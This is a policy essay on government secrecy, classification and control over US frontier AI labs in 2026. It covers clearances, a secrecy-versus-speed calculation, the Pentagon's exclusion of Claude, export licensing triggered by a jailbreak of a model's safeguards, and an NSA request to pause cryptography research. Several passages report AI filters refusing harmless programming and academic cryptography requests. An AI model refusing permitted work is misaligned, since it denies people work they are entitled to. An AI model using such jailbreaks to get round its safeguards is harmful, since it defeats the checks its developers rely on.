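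Telling scientists only what their own jobs required might have limited the damage. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted this restriction, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held regular meetings where scientists discussed one another's problems. He thought they would solve them faster that way. AI researchers would face the same choice between secrecy and speed under RAND's higher security levels.

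Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb, though it still had to find and process enough uranium. The case shows that spies can get through even very strict secrecy, but it doesn't show that secrecy was useless, since without it the Soviets would have learned more, and sooner. It's a weaker precedent for AI, because a delay of a year or two matters much less to a rival that already has trained researchers and working factories.

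Even people with security clearances sometimes leak government secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a cleared contractor, took a large collection of files from the National Security Agency. After the leak, according to AI Frontiers, the agency began requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks and watched its staff more closely. Both measures seem sensible for an AI lab.

### Researchers who would not or could not be cleared

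Nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, by one measure that covers roughly the top fifth of researchers and assigns each to the country of their first degree. Many could not get an American security clearance, and even successful checks can take months or years, while some insights in the field lose their value in weeks.

Some AI researchers would not want to work under secrecy rules. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that "if you tell top engineers they have to go live in rural North Dakota," they will join a start-up instead. Extending the rules to start-ups would remove that option, but some researchers could still move abroad, including to China, and take with them knowledge the rules were meant to keep from China.

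Nevo thinks the burden is smaller than people assume. Most staff at a lab never need to read a frontier model's weights directly, so the strictest rules for weights would affect only small groups. But nearly everyone on a research team works with insights. In its 2026 report, RAND therefore expects security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights. A government could guard weights tightly with a moderate loss of productivity, but classifying the research would reduce productivity much more.

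The specialists RAND consulted disagreed about whether the strictest security measures would be worthwhile, though neither side generally denied the threat or the drawbacks. Rosen also thinks the measures needed to defend against states, such as isolating systems and restricting what employees can see, could slow development (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

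A government that nationalized a frontier lab could also lose what made it valuable, according to jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of one. Labs have no fixed recipe for a leading model. They rely on tacit knowledge, which people have never fully written down, and on teams who work unusually well together. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it still had not regained a place among the leaders.

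jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to produce a version of Claude that no longer refuses certain military requests. The company complies, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganize. Investors become nervous, so the company struggles to pay for the chips it has ordered. The government guarantees its loans in return for board seats and more classified work, and clearance rules then divide the staff. Customers drift away, along with the money and feedback that helped to improve the next model. By the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

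Each step in jhallard's story is believable, but the company is unwilling and nearly everything goes wrong. If the government took over every leading lab at once, researchers would have fewer places to go. A company that joined a national project willingly, as Aschenbrenner expects, might lose far fewer people. Most of the damage in the story comes from coercion rather than secrecy. But two causes of that damage would still follow from strict secrecy at a privately owned lab, because clearances would divide the staff and the company would lose customers if it could not sell its best models.

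Tacit knowledge also makes theft less useful. A spy who copies a lab's files doesn't get the judgment of the people who wrote them, and a Chinese team would have to develop its own. So the more a lab depends on tacit knowledge, the more a government risks by disrupting the lab and the less it gains by hiding the files.

### A worked illustration

A simple calculation can illustrate, but not forecast, how the benefit of secrecy might balance against the slowdown it causes. Suppose that new insights add 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) of efficiency a year, Aschenbrenner's figure, and that the United States and its rival start level.

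Without state secrecy, the rival copies everything half a year late. It stays 0.25 OOM behind, so it needs 1.8 times as much computing power to get the same result. With secrecy, copying stops completely and the rival advances alone at 60 percent of the original American speed, or 0.3 OOM a year. But secrecy also slows American researchers. After two years, the totals are:

| Case | US progress | Rival's progress | US lead | Lead in computing power |
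|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state secrecy | 1.0 OOM | 0.75 OOM | 0.25 OOM | 1.8 times |
| Secrecy slows US work by 10 percent | 0.9 OOM | 0.6 OOM | 0.3 OOM | 2 times |
| Secrecy slows US work by 30 percent | 0.7 OOM | 0.6 OOM | 0.1 OOM | 1.3 times |

Secrecy barely helps in the second case and does harm in the third. With these numbers, if secrecy slows American work by 15 percent, it produces the same lead after two years as letting insights leak. Over a longer period secrecy does better, because the lead keeps growing as long as the United States remains faster, whereas the lead over a rival that copies stays the same. With a 30 percent slowdown, secrecy would take five years to catch up.

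Aschenbrenner estimates that secrecy is worth 10 to 100 times the computing power, but under these assumptions a rival would fall a factor of ten behind in two years only if it made no progress. If the rival advanced at 60 percent of American speed, the lead would be only a factor of 2.5, even if secrecy did not slow American progress.

The result depends just as much on the starting point. If the rival is already half a year behind when secrecy begins and can't access the insights it hasn't yet copied, the American lead after two years is 3.5 times with the smaller slowdown and 2.2 times with the larger one, so secrecy beats leaking in both cases. This starting point is probably closer to the present situation, although some of the most recent insights will already have leaked.

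Only the yearly gain of 0.5 OOM rests on measurement. RAND cites a study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed for a fixed result halved about every eight months, close to that pace. The pace may have changed since, and some estimates are far higher. The half-year copying delay is a guess, loosely based on the gap between public models, which also reflects chips and China's own research. The rival's speed is a guess with no such basis, and changing it greatly affects the result. If the rival moved at 80 percent of American speed instead of 60, secrecy with the smaller slowdown would leave a lead of only 1.3 times from a level start.

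Both slowdown estimates are guesses too, since neither Aschenbrenner nor RAND measured one. The calculation favors secrecy by assuming that it stops every leak, which secrecy at Los Alamos did not do. The slowdown would be the easiest of these guesses to check. A lab could put one research team under level 4 rules for six months and compare its output with that of a similar team.

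## Are lighter controls enough? US policy in 2026

Strict secrecy could make American labs lose much of the lead it is meant to protect, so the government has a good reason to try milder measures first. In August 2024, Cheng and Katzke (2024), of the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted in *Soft Nationalization* that it would. They listed 13 kinds of measures officials might use, including inspections, limits on customers, rules on what researchers may publish, and government shareholdings. They expected officials to combine these as worries about national security grew, and to nationalize companies outright only as a last resort.

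The two thought a full takeover was unlikely for practical reasons. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI labs were closely tied to the rest of their business. They also thought the government would mainly want control over military and security uses, which it could get without taking ownership. One reader objected that these obstacles would stop mattering if officials became very frightened of superintelligence. The reply was that politicians would take years to become that frightened and would try milder measures in the meantime.

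This forecast is hard to refute because almost anything a government does to an AI company counts as a step toward control. A stricter test is whether such measures get the government what it wants, and several cases from 2026 provide evidence on that.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first case concerned how the military could use a model it already had. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion to describe what followed. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department as secretary of war, told his staff to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such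 a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. The following week Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

The dispute prompted much discussion of nationalization. According to Claw Times, which summarizes a report in The Atlantic, officials had also threatened to make Anthropic hand over its technology on the government's terms. The Atlantic spoke to former officials, policy experts and legal scholars about possible forms of government control. The most extreme was a full seizure, with top researchers working in secure Pentagon facilities (SCIFs). The Atlantic thought this would "in all likelihood" not happen.

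Anthropic sued, with mixed results. A federal judge in California ruled in the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing its views on AI. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different procurement rule, by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not perform tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

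The government therefore won the right to stop buying from Anthropic, but it did not get Claude on the terms it wanted. The Cairo Review argues that once a model becomes indispensable, the state will no longer accept a supplier's veto. Claude was apparently not that indispensable, partly because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. But it was still useful. In early June, during the removal period, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reported to be using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

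Hegseth and Anthropic disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Government ownership would have helped Hegseth, but classification would not have, because it controls who can know how a model works. The dispute is therefore some evidence for nationalization, and the case for it would be much stronger if only one company could supply a model the military needed.

### Mythos and the June executive order

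Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos raised the separate question of who should have access to a dangerous model. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades. Anthropic restricted access through a program called Project Glasswing, and the US government was among those testing the model.

The Cairo Review argues that by restricting Mythos, Anthropic conceded the main premise behind state control, that some AI abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Anthropic did concede that somebody has to decide who gets such a model, but it doesn't follow that the government must. Still, a company that chooses the recipients itself will find it harder to object when officials want a say.

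By May the White House was considering a review of new models by several agencies before release. This was a reversal for President Trump, who on his first day back in office had rescinded a Biden order that made developers share their safety test results. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, warned that such reviews tend to grow. He wrote that China began by requiring companies to register their algorithms, and that regulators later withheld approval until a model's answers suited them politically. He wanted the government to rely instead on voluntary testing at CAISI, which Anthropic and OpenAI had allowed since 2024 and other leading labs had just joined.

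The order Trump signed on June 2 was close in form to what Loesel wanted, but it gave the main role to an intelligence agency. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorize a mandatory license or permit for publishing or releasing a model.

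An earlier draft, which the White House pulled back in May, would have allowed up to 90 days. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

This arrangement keeps the government's test secret but leaves the model unclassified. Officials who get early access have to protect the developer's confidential information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the process to operate much like a classified intelligence function. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that the NSA considers its model dangerous without learning exactly why.

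People still disagree about how voluntary the process is. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access and regular consultation before any major launch. A scholar quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* feared that a future administration could use the reviews to pressure companies over lawful content. He also doubted that each new model improves enough at hacking to need its own review.

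### Eighteen days in June

A week after the order, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release.

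Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the treasury secretary. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to provide either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

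The two sides described the reason for the directive differently. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. These accounts are compatible, since a foreign agency might use a jailbreak to get at the model's hacking skills. But if Anthropic's tests were right, such an agency had little to gain. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model the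 company tried could do the same.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the shutdown made anyone safer. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end. They cited no secret information, but many of them were losing a tool they used to defend networks.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in particular a power over emerging technologies that the Commerce Department had never used. Export specialists doubted that this power applied, because a foreigner who sends a question to a model on an American server does not receive the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions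 in a letter that Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted. They also asked whether he had consulted other agencies, as they believed the law required. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

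The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to organizations listed in an attachment to his letter and to their foreign employees. On June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back.

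OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On June 26, it released the model to a short list of partners the government had approved, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

For a few days, the government as well as the developers controlled who could use two of the best American models. This was about as close as Washington came in 2026 to state secrecy over commercial AI. But the restriction covered only the use of the models. The government did not classify the techniques behind them or require researchers to hold security clearances.

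The ban on foreign employees deserves more attention than it got. Anthropic itself had asked in 2025 for export controls on certain weights, and Lutnick's letter shows that export law can also apply inside the lab. If the Commerce Department applied the same rule to training techniques, companies would have to keep those techniques from many of their own researchers, much as they would under a clearance system.

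### What Congress considered

The two bills known for mentioning nationalization use the word in a much more limited way than their reputation suggests. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the first, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a hundred times the limit that MAGIC proposed. One of the program's eight tasks would be to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. Officials would write a proposal, and Congress would have to pass another law to act on it.

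The bill's other provisions are stronger. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and weights on request. They could not release a model unless they took part in the testing, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of a violation. The testing would be classified. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after that.

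Senator Marsha Blackburn released the second proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in March 2026. Roll Call (2026) described it as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, and it was still a draft in late April, according to her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). Its Energy Department program has the same name and 90-day deadline as the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and the phrase about nationalization that The Cairo Review quotes from it is identical in both. Blackburn seems to have adopted the earlier bill's plan, so the two texts are weaker evidence of growing support in Congress than if she had developed the idea independently.

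The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) raises the practical objection to both that requiring developers to give the government their weights creates another place for spies to steal them. The Department of Energy suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and foreign hackers broke into one of its nuclear weapons plants in July 2025. A developer could limit this danger by letting officials test the model on the developer's servers, but the bills would let the department demand a copy.

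President Trump is interested in public stakes in AI companies, which would be a third route to influence. The government has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, which The Cairo Review considers a precedent. Shares would give the government some of the profits and perhaps a vote, but Lutnick stopped two models without the government owning shares in their developers. Owning shares might make an administration more reluctant to stop a model again, because of the conflict of interest that Schneier and Sanders warned about.

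### What the companies offered

OpenAI asked for a "purely voluntary" arrangement in 2025, but by June 2026 it wanted Congress to make testing compulsory. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of Trump's order, proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. OpenAI also wanted a legal duty to protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders, and classified computers on which CAISI could run its tests. The proposal would make security compulsory but leave the models unclassified and privately owned.

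*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on the blueprint, points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every release. If the agency is short of staff, deadlines will pass and companies will release their models untested. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", though several of its rules depend on the term. It would also have Congress override state laws on the same subject, and Khan worries that those laws could disappear before the federal system works.

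Anthropic went further on June 10 and proposed its own framework. By Khan's account, it resembled the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Two days later the government blocked Anthropic's models without following any of the procedure the company had proposed. Anthropic repeated that officials should have the power to block models, but under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

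The bill Anthropic drafted for Congress was more cautious. Politico published the confidential text on October 16. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require the companies' evaluators to have a license. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage on overriding state laws. Based on the public evidence, Lutnick's order would probably have failed the draft's court test. That may be a point in the draft's favor, but officials often have to act on a suspected danger before they can prove it is imminent.

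Meanwhile the administration had returned to voluntary commitments. On September 29 President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

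### Do these controls make classification unnecessary?

| What the government wanted | What it used | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for any lawful military use | An ultimatum, then exclusion | A refusal |
| Early access to powerful models | A voluntary framework | A promise of expanded access from Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept from foreigners | Export licensing | Both models offline for everyone |
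| A limited release of GPT-5.6 | A request | A launch to approved partners only |
| Audits and safety teams | A voluntary accord | Commitments due by December 31 |
| Protection of American AI from theft | A statement of policy in the June order | No new security rules for labs |

One reading of this record is that the government doesn't need to classify or own anything. Without doing either, it took a leading product off the market within hours, influenced a competitor's launch and secured promises about future models. Loesel and the Foundation for American Innovation would go further and say the government doesn't need to compel companies either, because they were already submitting their models for tests.

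The Cairo Review and Rasser instead conclude that improvised control shows the need for formal authority. The Cairo Review says that cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the process in June, and it expects governments to respond to such episodes by seeking more power. It forecasts that Washington will first monitor what companies are doing, then set conditions on what they release, then run classified projects inside them, and will consider outright nationalization only if these steps fail or a crisis intervenes. It also warns that foreign customers who fear being cut off will find Chinese open models more attractive. Some European lawmakers were already calling Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

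In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of frontier models. It would have emergency powers designed for AI, enough money and staff, safeguards against industry influence, and eventually agreements with allies to accept one another's reviews. Rasser answers the usual objection, that companies or politicians would capture such an agency, by arguing that something like capture has already happened. In June, one company's untested claim about another company's product was enough to take that product offline. This is a good answer, but permanent powers would also make the agency more valuable to capture.

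The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The agency Rasser proposes would be a regulator that could order a company to delay or fix a model, while the company stayed private and its research stayed unclassified. The events of June strongly support giving the government a clear legal power over releases, with published criteria and a way to appeal. That power would address most of what went wrong, but it would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute, which was about a supplier's right to refuse.

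It would also do little for people whose main worry is the theft of algorithmic insights. All the successful measures in the table control who uses a finished model or who tests it. A spy in an American lab could have kept copying training methods throughout the 18 days when the public could not use Fable 5. OpenAI's proposed security duty covers only weights, and the accord's audits will help protect insights only if the standards due in January include them. Lighter controls could also protect insights, through compulsory security standards of the kind that Mitch and colleagues studied, but the government had not imposed any such standards by early December 2026.

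## The NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research

By the autumn of 2026, the NSA had reportedly asked the leading labs to pause research that used AI to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps outsiders from reading bank transfers, private messages and government secrets. This went further than the June controls, which stopped people from using two models but did not restrict research inside the labs. The request is the closest a US agency is known to have come to seeking secrecy over a line of AI research.

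*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, reported that private talks between the administration and the labs had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

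The public learned of this on December 2. The NSA (2026) advised everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It called the companies' discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, but the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

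On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The companies did not name an algorithm or announce a pause.

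### What the agency reportedly asked for

The New York Times reported the request on December 3, citing people familiar with the matter. According to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to halt cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had complied.

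On December 6, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

The NSA replied on December 8 that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with the labs to protect them from foreign spies (quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026)). *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), a Scripps News report, said the agency was disputing the reports of a request. But the NSA's statement was narrower than a denial of the request. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) pointed out that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography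 research. An official could ask three companies to stop work in one field and still sincerely believe that the NSA was not slowing technology down.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | Labs privately warn officials about their progress | Press report; the companies confirm that they reported weaknesses, but give no dates |
| October | Anthropic's cryptography research goes on hold | One unnamed source |
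| Mid-November | OpenAI's research chief tells staff to stop using its AI on problems that could break cryptography | Press report |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes to a standstill | Unnamed sources |
| Some weeks before December 3 | NSA asks for a pause and a small coordinated team | Unnamed sources; NSA has not addressed it directly |
| December 2 | NSA issues its public warning | Official notice |
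| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access and are withholding methods | Joint statement |
| December 8 | NSA says it is not slowing technology | Official statement |

The NSA probably made the request in some form. Three news organizations reported it, and the agency did not deny it outright when it had an easy chance to. The details are much less certain, including how far each company complied and whether OpenAI's internal instruction was connected to the agency.

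Under the reported request, confining the work to a small team would keep a discovery secret once someone had made it, while a pause would be meant to prevent the discovery. A pause is closer to what the MIRI researchers want for research that might lead to superintelligence.

### The papers Anthropic did publish

Both companies say the unpublished findings are unrelated to four papers that Anthropic released on November 30. Those papers concern lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum standards. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported that the unpublished findings prompted the NSA's warning but did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and online banking. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, writes that the New York Times later named another widely used family, elliptic-curve cryptography, as an area of concern.

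The published papers include a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices. According to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), using it against today's systems would take quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions". Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) recounts that Anthropic shared the results privately in November before publishing them. Anthropic had done something similar in the summer with the attacks described in its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which targeted HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Those attacks did not put any working system at risk.

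The company published some of its cryptography results and withheld others, apparently because someone could soon have used them against systems that people rely on. A rule that classified all AI research on cryptography would have covered both kinds. The lattice papers were also useful to defenders, because they tested the mathematics that everyone was about to depend on.

### Why this case suits secrecy

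Officials would find it much easier to justify classifying a weakness in a cipher than a slightly better training method. The weakness is a specific piece of mathematics, and so far probably only a small number of people at two or three companies know it. The harm is also easier to describe, since someone who could exploit the weakness might read protected messages or forge a signature.

The new standards use different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses, so the secret loses most of its value to an attacker once people have switched. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027. By contrast, the United States could not make a stolen training method worthless by changing anything on its own computers.

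Few of the secrets that Aschenbrenner or Gladstone AI wanted to protect are like this one. Hundreds of researchers use training methods every day, and often nobody can tell in advance which methods matter. The case is therefore decent evidence that a government and a few companies can keep a dangerous result quiet for some months, but weak evidence that they could do the same for frontier research in general.

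Withholding a result does not remove the model's ability to find it, and another lab with a comparable model could look for the same weakness. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commentator who expects Chinese open models to make the discoveries six to nine months later, and guesses closer to twelve months. All of these estimates are shorter than the several years that replacing the internet's encryption was expected to take.

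Switching to new encryption in 2027 would not protect messages that adversaries copied in 2026, and the NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The secret would have to last as long as those messages stayed sensitive.

These flaws arguably strengthen the case for guarding model weights, because a spy who steals a model that can find them could use it to find them again, and for much else. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the labs' cryptography work, and the companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models. The risk of theft is not a reason to classify the research, however.

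### Careful disclosure or less discovery

Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the case for holding back dangerous details. She welcomes closer coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks defenders may need time to assess and fix a flaw before others hear of it. But she opposes slowing the research. People trust a cipher because experts have tried to break it and failed, and she sees no reason to think that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is common among cryptographers.

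Anthropic and OpenAI, which had reportedly paused their research, cited her in their joint statement, publicly endorsing an argument against doing so. Sam Altman sounded more comfortable with the government's role. On a podcast released the next day, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how the work proceeds and "who sees what when". If officials do decide that, the arrangement is state secrecy in the sense used here, even if the research isn't formally classified.

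Mowshowitz reluctantly argues for a pause, which he thinks would gain between a few months and a year or two. But nobody would know what was about to break, so it would be harder to persuade people to upgrade. General progress in AI would also continue during the pause, so the labs might break things very quickly once they resumed. He would still support a pause if the consequences of a break were bad enough.

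He may be right in the short run, since a few weeks' delay could give officials time to understand a finding and warn the people who need to act. A long pause looks much worse, because it would stop American labs from testing the post-quantum standards just as the government was urging everyone to adopt them, while Chinese researchers would be free to continue.

Around December 8, Anthropic barred customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Its filters also cover attacks on the post-quantum replacements. The company expects the rule to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models, but says it may block some harmless work in number theory and the design of new ciphers. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, says colleagues were already having ordinary academic requests refused. He fears that researchers will move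 into the labs and do "effectively classified" work there. Anthropic set the rule itself, and no public evidence shows that the NSA asked for it, although Reuters had reported two days earlier that the agency was considering such limits.

The NSA is also an awkward choice of gatekeeper, because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls that the agency secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, which the standards agency NIST later withdrew. If the NSA saw every new weakness first, it would sometimes have a reason to leave one unrepaired. In this case, though, it seems to have done the opposite, since by VandeHei's account it issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

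### A review that the public cannot see

VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the process to "a secret regulatory regime". The June order had given the agency a public but voluntary role in testing.

VandeHei nevertheless concludes that the government's approach "seems like smart, proactive thinking", mainly because no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption emergency. This supports involving the NSA but does little to justify keeping its decisions secret. He says it is unclear why officials keep the heavier regulation quiet. He does not name the models or explain why they were stopped, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews prevented something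 dangerous or merely delayed a product.

### Did anyone classify the research?

No formal classification of the companies' research had become public by December 8. The NSA was reportedly considering requiring security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and requiring that it see significant findings first. It had shared proposed rules with the companies, but Geo News reported that Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers and bar them from it.

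No official is publicly known to have called for classification either. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, came fairly close on December 8, when he proposed that the government might reserve certain dangerous AI capabilities, including breaking encryption, for its own institutions and national laboratories. That would limit who may have the capabilities, which is closer to partial nationalization than to classification. Some commentators want more, including Evan Miyazono, whom Mowshowitz quotes as saying he will believe that Washington understands AI when it requires clearances for all research on making models more capable.

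The current order on classification would easily cover the NSA's own AI tests of cryptographic standards, whose results the agency reportedly guards closely, but not a company's independent findings. If the small team in the reported request worked under an NSA contract, however, the government could probably classify its discoveries without a new law.

A compulsory rule for private research would face the free speech objections that Mark and Scher describe. The NSA can avoid those objections as long as the companies do what it asks, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with private centrifuge research in the 1960s.
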